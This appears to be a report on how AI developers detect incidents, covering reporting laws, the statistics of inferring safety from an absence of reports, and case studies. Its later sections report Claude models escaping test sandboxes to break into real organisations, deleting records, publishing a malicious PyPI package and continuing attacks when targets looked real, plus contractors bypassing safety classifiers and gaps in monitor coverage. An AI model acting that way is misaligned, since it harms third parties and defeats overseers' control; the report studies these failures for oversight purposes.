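Fixing a fault in an open model is harder, because the developer can publish a better version but users have to choose to install it. Xu and colleagues followed Ollama servers that ran versions with known security flaws, and found that between 0.43% and 2.90% of them, depending on the flaw, had upgraded by the end of the study. Many of the others had disappeared from the scans. Replacing a model is a separate decision from updating the software that runs it, but people who neglect a security fix probably don't follow news about faults in their model either.

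A software firm that kept a pharmacist's question and the exact version of the model that answered it could rerun the question a year later, as could a hospital with an on-premises model. If the model is open-weight, outside researchers could also repeat the test and check whether an error in the answer came from the original model or from someone's fine-tuning.

Developers could do more to make sure such findings reach them. They could publish an address for fault reports alongside the weights and ask people who fine-tune the model to pass it on. They could also ask the largest hosts how many accounts they close each month for misusing the model. Hosts already know this number and could share it without revealing any customer's text.

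## Who else notices harm, and what reaches the developer

An address for fault reports is useful only if someone outside the developer notices harm, suspects the AI and has a reason to report it. A medical case from 2025 met nearly all of these conditions, but the developer still had little information to act on.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which doctors often saw a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide. Once he had recovered enough, he said that he had consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet and had then used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. The doctors could not get a record of the conversation. They guessed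 from the dates that he had used one of two older versions of ChatGPT, and when they asked one of them a similar question, its answer included bromide.

The man survived and told his doctors about the chatbot, and they wrote a paper about the case. But without a record of the conversation, nobody could establish whether ChatGPT had suggested eating bromide or had mentioned it for some other purpose, such as cleaning.

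### Hospitals and hotlines

Most hospital staff who notice harm would not learn that an AI model was involved. For example, a doctor who sees a bad reaction between two medicines may report it to the drug regulator, but neither the doctor nor the patient is likely to know that a pharmacist had asked an AI model about the combination.

Hotline staff sometimes hear about AI directly, when a distressed caller repeats what a chatbot told them. But their job is to help the caller, and confidentiality rules would usually prevent them from passing on the account name and time that a developer needs to find the conversation. Child-protection hotlines have closer links with AI companies, but most reports between them go from the companies to the hotlines.

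### Users and the businesses that serve them

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-down button, which sends OpenAI a copy of the conversation. This works only if the user knows that the answer was bad, and only in OpenAI's own app. A pharmacist using another firm's program built on the same model would have to complain to that firm.

A case against Air Canada shows where such complaints can stop. In November 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Moffatt kept a screenshot and complained to the airline, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The published decision records the chatbot's error, but not who made the chatbot or whether it used a language model.

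A business that learns its chatbot gave a bad answer can often fix the problem without the developer's help by adding a warning, changing the chatbot's instructions or linking to the right page. This helps its own customers but leaves the model unchanged for everyone else.

### Security firms and cyber agencies

Security firms and national cyber agencies have the skills to investigate and good reasons to publish, but a victim's computers rarely record which model an attacker used. Developers sometimes have that evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian espionage group that took over hotels' guest WiFi to steal data and install malware. Microsoft had reported on that method in July. Anthropic could add how the group used Claude, which included rebuilding its malware whenever a security product detected it.

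Security firms and developers can share information. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and a security firm that finds an access key inside a piece of malware can ask the provider to look up the account. But the key may belong to an innocent customer. In another case from the September report, criminals stole a company's AI access key through one of its software vendors and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The retailer could see a break-in and the key's owner could perhaps see an unusually large bill, but neither had much reason to connect the two.

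### Journalists, courts and regulators

Journalists normally ask a company for comment before publishing, so a story about a named model will almost certainly reach its developer. But a story has to interest readers, and a hundred slightly wrong answers about medicines probably won't interest them.

Lawsuits can produce much better evidence, but slowly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. On the day they filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The family could identify the product and quote its answers because ChatGPT saves conversations by default. If the program had kept no history, they might never have suspected it was involved.

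Regulators can demand records, but usually only after an incident is public. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI in September 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and soon served a subpoena for more details.

### Can a law require reports of unknown incidents?

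Laws that require developers to report incidents don't fully solve this problem, because in California, New York and the EU the deadline for a report starts only when the developer knows something about the incident. The EU goes furthest by also asking developers to look for incidents.

The table compares California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California law from a collection of AI laws. The text of the RAISE Act is from New York State Senate's *Reporting* and *Definitions*, and the English text of the Code is from Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

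| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| Who must report | Whoever trained the model, if training took more than 10^26 operations | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it did | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
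| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Customer-run and open-weight copies | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption |

Suppose criminals use a downloaded copy of a very large open-weight model to plan a chemical attack that kills 60 people in January. In March the police find the model on a seized laptop, and a local newspaper prints the model's name. In May the police write to the developer.

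If nobody at the developer saw the newspaper, the reporting period starts in May under all three texts. If an employee did see it in March, New York's 72 hours arguably started then, since the article gave the developer grounds for a reasonable belief. In California, the developer could argue that it had not "discovered" the incident until the police confirmed it. Under the EU Code, the developer would have ten days from May, but it would already have fallen short if it had not been checking the press, because signatories promise to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases.

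The Code also commits signatories to tell users, and businesses that build on their models, how to report an incident. Its suggested monitoring methods include anonymous reporting channels and watching software repositories, public forums and known malware. Several of these suit open-weight models because they don't require access to anyone's prompts. But signatories need only "consider" the suggested methods, and the Code doesn't say how often or how thoroughly to check.

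The Code says that information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer finds out, so developers should keep track of it beforehand. A signatory that lacks some of the required details can say so in its report. Such gaps are likely to be common when the customer had zero data retention.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. But the underlying duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The EU has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

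California's law also contains a weak duty to look for incidents. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it identifies critical safety incidents. But each developer writes its own description, so one that promised only to examine its own logs would have no obligation to search for misuse of copies it doesn't host.

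### Which copies and which harms

These texts contain no exemption for incidents that occur while a model is running on someone else's computer. California and New York define deployment to include making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers both publishing weights and licensing a copy to a bank. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes New York's law as applying to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so the law would cover a frontier model that a Manhattan hospital runs on its own servers.

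The size thresholds exclude many open-weight models. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, which is above the EU threshold but well below the American one. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model to remove its safeguards probably has no duty to report under the American laws, which cover people who have themselves used the amount of computing power the laws specify. Hosting companies, hospitals and software firms don't have to report either, unless they have trained a model with that much computing power. The duty therefore falls on the developer, which may not know what happened, and the people who saw it have no obligation to tell the developer.

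Reporting rules cover even less of classified use. Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from lawful federal government activity. If the US military's use of Claude Gov killed civilians in a lawful operation, Anthropic would probably not have to report the deaths, even if it learned of them.

Most ordinary harm falls outside the American laws too. If a pharmacist trusts a model's wrong answer and one patient dies, the developer would have nothing to report under California's law, because no one lost control of the model and the law's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under the EU Code, a signatory whose model led to a single death has to report it within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. Even incidents involving rogue AI agents can fall outside California's definition. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first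 rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the break-in at Hugging Face serious enough to require a report.

American reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors less has less to report. This perverse incentive may also have only a small effect, because developers have other reasons to monitor, including lawsuits and their own reputations. But a regulator that compares two developers by their number of reports could easily favour the one that monitored less.

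### Reports from the public

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through the portal described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This could help with incidents that the developer doesn't know about, but the law makes it a poor way to inform the developer. Cal OES must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. It may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the reporting provisions don't require it to tell the developer.

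The law also requires a report to include details such as the date and a short description, but unlike the EU Code, it doesn't require the model's name. A Californian who knows which model was involved could tell the developer through the contact route that every frontier developer must publish when it releases a new model.

Under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the state's first summary of the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027. The summary must be anonymised, so it is unlikely to show which developers learned of an incident from outsiders.

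### Public incident databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually a link to a news story. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group stories about the same event. Each entry names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and those harmed. Entries for scams that use faked video often list the developer as unknown. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

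The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software to scan a large stream of news articles, pick out those that seem to describe harm from AI or a plausible risk of it, and group them into events. It has counted hundreds of events in a single month, compared with an average of about 19 a month in the AI Incident Database in 2024. The gap reflects how the events are collected and the inclusion of risks that have not yet caused harm, more than how dangerous AI was that year. Either total can also rise when journalists become more interested in AI.

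Both collections reflect the press's preferences, including one for famous names. A victim who says "ChatGPT" may mean any chatbot, and a reporter may have no way to check. The collections therefore probably overcount incidents involving the best-known products and undercount those involving obscure fine-tuned models.

A developer that searches these databases will therefore find mostly incidents that were already in the news, and is unlikely to find an error that never reached a journalist. The databases can still reveal patterns, such as the same failure in several countries, and stories in small outlets that a press office would miss. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that the EU wants its own incident monitoring to align with the OECD's reporting framework, which could eventually let researchers compare press accounts with official reports.

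### What developers publish about misuse

Developers' misuse reports don't depend on journalists, but they cover only accounts the developer could watch. Anthropic's September report covers only operations the company found and disrupted. Misuse through the older Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, where nobody keeps the text, is unlikely to appear in it. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so readers can't use the number of cases to estimate how common misuse is.

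The child-safety figures are limited in a similar way. Anthropic says its detection of abuse images covers its first-party services, so its reports to the US clearing house do not cover every Claude model that cloud companies resell. Only 193 of the reports from the first half of 2026, about 1%, concerned problems such as grooming, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Because images are much easier to detect, the small number is weak evidence that the other problems are rare.

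Anthropic found no malicious activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). It attributes this to the models' extra safeguards. That may be right, and Anthropic could see more than usual because it was storing text for these models from June. But the models had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

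### Designs for better reporting

Proposals for AI reporting often start with the developer. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that the organisations that develop and deploy frontier systems have significant access to safety information and should share it with government, industry and civil society. That is a good argument for sharing test results, but it is weaker for harm involving a model on a customer's network, because the developer may have no information to share. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, conclude that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

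In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) review the literature and nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. They list seven choices that designers have to make, including who submits and receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporting is mandatory, and whether reporters can stay anonymous. The choice of who submits matters most for the gaps described here, because a mandatory system that takes reports only from developers can't collect what only a pharmacist or a hospital knows.

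American aviation has long had a system for people in the pharmacist's position. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can confidentially report mistakes to NASA, which is not their regulator. NASA removes the reporters' names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

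A similar system for AI could let the pharmacist safely admit to trusting a wrong answer. But while a pilot knows what type of aircraft they were flying, the pharmacist may know only the name of the dispensing program, so somebody would still have to ask the software firm which model and version it was running that day.

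## What the absence of reported incidents can prove

Even a well-designed reporting system may receive no reports for a year. How much a developer can conclude from that depends on how many times people used the model, how often a use leads to serious harm, and how likely the harm is to be detected.

### From silence to a number

Call the number of uses N, the rate of serious harm per use r, and the detection probability d.

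1. In N uses, the developer should expect about rN incidents.
2. It should expect to hear about rNd of them.
3. If incidents are rare and unconnected, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare events. The chance of no reports at all is e^(−rNd).
4. That chance falls to 5% when rNd is about 3.
5. So if nobody has reported anything, the developer can be 95% confident that r is no higher than about 3/(Nd).

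Medical statisticians use the same rule without d, because clinical trial staff examine every patient. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in a trial and none has a seizure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. An AI developer that leaves out d assumes it hears about every victim.

In an invented example, a model handles 100 million sessions in a year and nobody reports a serious incident. The developer keeps logs for 60% of the sessions, where d is 0.2. The other 40% take place under zero data retention (ZDR) or on customers' own machines, where d is 0.01.

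| | Sessions | d | Sessions × d | Upper bound on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed part alone | 60 million | 0.2 | 12 million | 15 |
| Unobserved part alone | 40 million | 0.01 | 0.4 million | 300 |
| Everything, if harm is equally common in both parts | 100 million | mixed | 12.4 million | 24 |

If d had been 1 everywhere, the bound would have been 3 incidents. The more realistic bound of 24 is still fairly reassuring, but it holds only if harm is equally common in both parts, in which case only about 10 of the 24 would be in the unobserved part. Without that assumption, the developer's only evidence about the unobserved part is the absence of reports, and 300 incidents there would produce no reports about one time in 20.

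The formula also requires reports to go missing independently of each other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's reporting address forwards everything to an inbox that nobody reads. Then the chance of receiving no reports is at least 10% however many people are harmed, so the developer can't calculate a 95% bound. Sending a test message to the address would be more useful, because it could reveal the fault.

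### Has anything happened at all?

Sometimes the question is whether a serious incident has occurred, rather than how often. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. If p is the probability that the developer assigned to an incident beforehand, then after silence it should be

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the developer starts at 10%. A year without reported incidents lowers the probability to about 1% if d is 0.9, but only to about 8% if d is 0.2 and 9.9% if d is 0.01. In the last two cases the estimate changes little, so the developer's safety argument still rests on whatever justified the original 10%.

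This calculation is for a single incident. The absence of reports is stronger evidence against harms that would have happened repeatedly, because each incident is another chance for somebody to report. If harm would have meant five separate incidents, each with d at 0.2, the probability of harm falls to about 3.5%.

### Why the reports cannot reveal d

All of these results need a value for d, but a developer can't estimate it from its reports because the expected number of reports depends on r and d only through their product. Twelve reports could come from 12 incidents that were all reported, or from 1,200 incidents of which one in 100 was reported.

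Drug regulators have had this problem for decades. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study of 20,854 reports, concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the different influences on reporting, which include how new the drug is, how severe the reaction is, media attention and changes in the law. A rise in reports is also ambiguous. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* describes an increase in reports to the European Medicines Agency's database after new legislation took effect in 2012. The increase seems to have come mainly from patients and other non-professionals reporting non-serious reactions, so it does not necessarily mean that the drugs had become more harmful.

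A developer with an independent estimate of r can learn something about d from the absence of reports. In the invented pharmacy example, 3 of 5,000 test answers were dangerous, and pharmacists missed 3 of 60 planted errors. Together, these rates imply that 3 dangerous answers get past a pharmacist for every 100,000 questions. If pharmacists asked a million questions that year, about 30 dangerous answers got past them. If a third of those made a patient seriously ill, the developer should expect ten cases. It heard of none, which would be less than 5% likely if d were above about 0.3.

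The developer's own figures suggest that it had a year without reported incidents because reports weren't reaching it. It had cited that year as evidence that pharmacists catch the model's mistakes. The test questions may have been harder than real ones, or pharmacists may be more careful with real patients, but the developer would have to show that.

### Measuring d from outside

Measuring d requires finding incidents without relying on reports, then checking how many of them were also reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected studies that had done this for drugs. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did it for a glaucoma medicine and an artificial tear, comparing the rate of reactions per 10,000 daily doses in a database of voluntary reports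 with the rate in a study that actively looked for them.

The often-quoted estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of drug reactions dates from 2006. The figures collected in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* give a developer limited reason to hope that serious harms are reported at much higher rates. The last column of this table applies the 3/d rule to those figures.

| Severe reaction | Cases studied | Share reported | Expected cases that silence can't rule out |
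|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 674 | 4% | 75 |
| Anaphylaxis from drugs other than antimicrobials | 80 | 47.5% | 6 |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 81 | 71.6% | 4 |

All three reactions can kill, and the illness in the first row is itself a severe skin reaction. The studies differ in country, period and method, so reporting habits can't explain the whole gap between 4% and 71.6%. Still, a value of d taken from one kind of severe harm could be wrong by a factor of 18 when applied to another. Reporting habits do matter, though. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Two hospitals running the same AI model could therefore have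 quite different values of d.

Two incomplete sources can be combined to estimate the total number of incidents. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists developed it by marking animals, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose a software firm receives complaints about 40 harmful answers, and a separate audit of patients' charts finds 30, 12 of which also appear in the complaints. The complaints include 12 of the audit's 30 cases, or 40%. If they also include 40% of all cases, there were about 100 cases in total.

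The estimate works only if the two sources are independent and every case had some chance of appearing in each. If another 900 patients had fallen ill at home without filing a complaint or going to hospital, neither source would include them and the estimate would still be 100. Cases conspicuous enough to appear in one source also tend to appear in the other, so the method usually underestimates the total.

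Estimating d from the overlap between two lists also requires some incidents, because two empty lists have no overlap to measure. A developer whose model has never had a reported serious incident would have to estimate d from milder, more common failures, or stage incidents and count how many its monitoring catches. It would then have to argue that the result also applies to serious incidents. The AI cases that hint at the true value of d, such as the break-ins Anthropic found only by searching stored transcripts, are too few to establish it.

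### Users who move out of sight

The bound of 24 incidents is based on the assumption that harm is equally common where the developer can look and where it can't. That might be true of honest mistakes, though hospitals and law firms with ZDR ask riskier questions than most people. It is a bad assumption for deliberate misuse, because people who expect a developer to ban them have a reason to go where it can't see them.

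Suppose that 100 of the year's sessions lead to serious deliberate harm, and that these are split like all the others, with 60 in the observed part and 40 in the unobserved part. The developer should expect about 12 reports. It then gets better at banning criminals, and 57 of the 60 observed harmful sessions move to the unobserved part, perhaps through stolen credentials for a ZDR customer's account. The expected number of reports falls by 87%, to about 1.6, although the number of harmful sessions has not changed, and there is a one-in-five chance of no reports.

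Real bans also stop some people completely, so this is close to a worst case. The effect depends on whose model people use unobserved. If a criminal leaves ChatGPT for another company's open-weight model, OpenAI can no longer observe the misuse, but its safety argument doesn't have to cover it either. If DeepSeek bans a user, they can switch to a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's own model, which DeepSeek's safety argument still has to cover.

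Vetting could make deliberate misuse rarer among zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers than among ordinary ones. A developer can partly check this, because real-time classifiers also run on ZDR traffic. If the classifiers flag the same share of requests as cyberattacks in both groups, that is some evidence that misuse is equally common in both, at least for the kinds of misuse the classifiers recognise. Developers can't make this check for copies of a model running on other people's machines.

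### What engineers require of a quiet record

Safety engineers have argued for decades about when a good record justifies trust. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic and software safety systems, lets engineers use a component that was not designed to the standard if it is "proven in use". An annex to the first edition (IEC, 2000) uses the same 3/N rule to tabulate the experience required. For software that runs continuously, the second-lowest of the four safety levels requires 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, and the highest requires 3 billion.

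The annex lets engineers add together hours from different sites only if the software version is identical, the pattern of use is similar, and there is an effective system for reporting and documenting failures. The *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) from the 61508 Association, an industry group, calls the standard's requirements "very demanding". Its minimum list of evidence includes a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, records of the hours in use, and proof that somebody regularly reviews the data.

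These conditions would be hard for a typical AI model to meet. Anthropic was selling a successor to Claude Fable 5 within three months, and under the version rule the count would have restarted from zero. Developers of open-weight models have no record of how many hours their models are used and often don't know which altered version a host is running.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, think even the standard's annex gives sparse and sometimes misleading guidance. They say some developers want to "put in the numbers" from operating records and read off a safety level. They argue that the mathematics applies only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones and every failure has been detected.

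A record without incidents may not predict how software handles inputs missing from that record. For example, a specific combination of inputs might switch software into a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its job. The maintainer's records contain no examples of this combination because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal use. A customer's use could match those records in every other respect, and the software would still fail when it received that combination. Language models have a similar vulnerability. If somebody publishes a new jailbreak in March, the absence of reported incidents through February provides very little evidence about April.

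Their condition on detection is stricter than the formula that divides by d to account for missed failures. But using that formula requires knowing d, and a developer doesn't know d without a second source of evidence.

A safeguard can also hide the faults it corrects. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, lists this among the problems with relying on a component's record, along with people tolerating software glitches and not reporting failures that did little damage. In the pharmacy, as long as pharmacists catch 19 of every 20 dangerous answers, few patients are harmed and the model looks safer than it is. If the pharmacists come to trust the model and stop checking, harm could rise twentyfold with no change in the model.

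### Why long records prove so little about rare events

The best-known analysis of this problem is by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked what an observer with no other knowledge could conclude from software that had never failed. If it has run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

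t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For critical systems on civil airliners, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even odds that a system will run for another billion hours without a failure, an observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years on one machine.

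They also considered observers who have other knowledge, and found that a feasible amount of testing barely changes what those observers believe. In one example, engineers who want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours essentially have to believe the system meets that target before they start testing.

If the observer notices only a fraction d of failures, the same calculation applies with dt₀ in place of t₀. A billion hours without a reported failure then provides only as much evidence as 200 million hours with perfect detection if d is 0.2, or 10 million if d is 0.01.

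AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because a popular model can quickly accumulate 100 million sessions. That is plenty of use to learn from for moderately rare harms, and d usually limits what developers can learn about them.

### Would a catastrophe be noticed?

A developer can accept all of this and still reply that the worst harms are visible without logs. If someone used its model to plan a nerve-agent attack that killed hundreds of people, the attack would make the news whether the planner had used ChatGPT, a ZDR account or a downloaded copy. For such events d is close to 1 in every channel, so the observability gap doesn't matter for the worst harms.

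This is a good reply, and for some disasters it is correct. A chemical attack that killed a thousand people this year would be public knowledge. If no such attack has happened, we know that no model contributed to one, even without evidence about how models were used.

But a short record without catastrophes can't show that they are as rare as a safety case requires, even if every catastrophe would be noticed. The chatbot safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched aims for a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Three years without such an event, with perfect detection, gives a 95% upper bound of one per year. Supporting the target by this method alone would take 30 million years without one. Counting sessions instead of years doesn't help. After 100 million sessions without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3 per 100 million sessions, which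 is three catastrophes next year for a model that handles the same number of sessions.

A model's role in a disaster is also harder to detect when similar disasters happen without AI. Criminals were shutting down hospitals' computers with ransomware long before they had AI agents. When it happens again, everyone can see the damage, but the developer won't know its model was involved unless investigators establish that the attackers used a model and which one. If investigators detect the use of a model in half the attacks that involve one, and identify the model in half of those, d is 0.25.

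Widespread harm can also go unnoticed if it consists of many ordinary-looking cases. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because a clinical trial had shown a raised risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers led by David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Heart attacks are common, so no single case gave a doctor much reason to suspect the drug. Harm from a widely used AI model's bad medical advice could go unnoticed in the same way.

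Near misses are the developer's best chance of learning about a catastrophe before it happens, but they are much less visible than catastrophes. Suppose that for every attempt that ends in catastrophe, 99 fail for some reason, such as a faulty recipe or an arrest. If the developer learns of one failed attempt in five, there is about a 95% chance that it will hear of at least one before the first catastrophe. If it learns of one in 100, the chance is about 50%. Real-time classifiers help because the developer can count blocked requests for weapon recipes as near misses, even under zero data retention, but it can't count failed attempts by people using a downloaded copy of the model.

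Finally, if a developer learns that its safety argument was wrong only after hundreds of people have died, it is too late to save them. The developer can switch the model off to protect others only where it runs the model on its own servers.

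## Incidents that went unnoticed where records existed

Developers can observe their own staff, contractors and testers much more closely than they can observe any customer. They can store every transcript for as long as they like and read it without asking permission. Serious incidents should therefore be easiest to notice promptly during internal use and testing. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several incidents in these settings, and some had lasted for months.

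### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic uses outside vendors to supply people who talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. In May 2025 it began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. The vendors vetted these people, but many vendors' screening was too weak to stop the kind of person the classifiers are meant for.

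The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flagged requests. The log therefore had no entries from the platforms, just as it would have if nobody had asked a dangerous question. The absence of entries should have seemed odd, because there were contractors whose job was to try to get dangerous answers out of the models, and their attempts should have produced flags. The Next Web does not report how Anthropic eventually discovered the gap.

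Anthropic still had the transcripts, though. It ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that a person had sent in those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.
- 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62, plus a random sample of 30 of the deliberate attempts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered information that could be used for good or bad purposes.

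This is fairly reassuring, but that depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The model flagged hundreds of deliberate attempts, so it can recognise dangerous requests. The Next Web doesn't report how many attempts the model missed, or mention anyone checking a sample of unflagged transcripts.

Anthropic also points out that the conversations were mostly short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, explains the reasoning that serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is about 2,700 each, so many contractors did use the models repeatedly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), also thinks that a single exchange could matter a great deal to somebody stuck on one step. Anthropic concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely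 to exist, and it corrected the risk rating it had published in February.

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a second problem in the same place. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic could then use its logs to check what the contractors had done.

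### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, built some of these exercises. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. In four incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

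In one incident, Claude took data in bulk from a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. The removal did not lead anyone to learn that an AI company's test had produced the package.

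On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs, and the next day it found three break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

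Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of runs, one of which contained a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, about seven months earlier.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress who had been pressing Anthropic for details, wrote to the company that he saw nothing in its answers to suggest its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that it had not said whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before July 23. Anthropic calls its search proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but the search was prompted by a disclosure by its competitor OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

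### What the transcripts made possible

Anthropic's records were very useful once it knew what to look for. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four known cases, but four cases are a small test. A method that caught only about half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The result makes a large number of undiscovered break-ins unlikely, but there could still be a few.

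Anthropic could also correct its own explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour, partly because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It was reassured that the most recent of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it realised the target was real.

Anthropic then restarted the models from points within the stored transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. The research model carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 usually carried on even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that in July the company relied too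 much on what Claude had written about its beliefs. Anthropic could not have run these experiments with only a victim's account of a break-in.

Anthropic also used the transcripts to test its newer safeguards on real cases. Its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. One new type of monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying.

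### How much the monitors read

Anthropic was already using Claude models to review its staff's use of AI before these discoveries. Its August risk report gave the share of traffic that these monitors read, and rud.is set out the figures:

| Internal traffic | Share read |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | All |
| Other answers with extended reasoning, where the model used tools | 5% |
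| Potentially consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic where the model used tools | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently |

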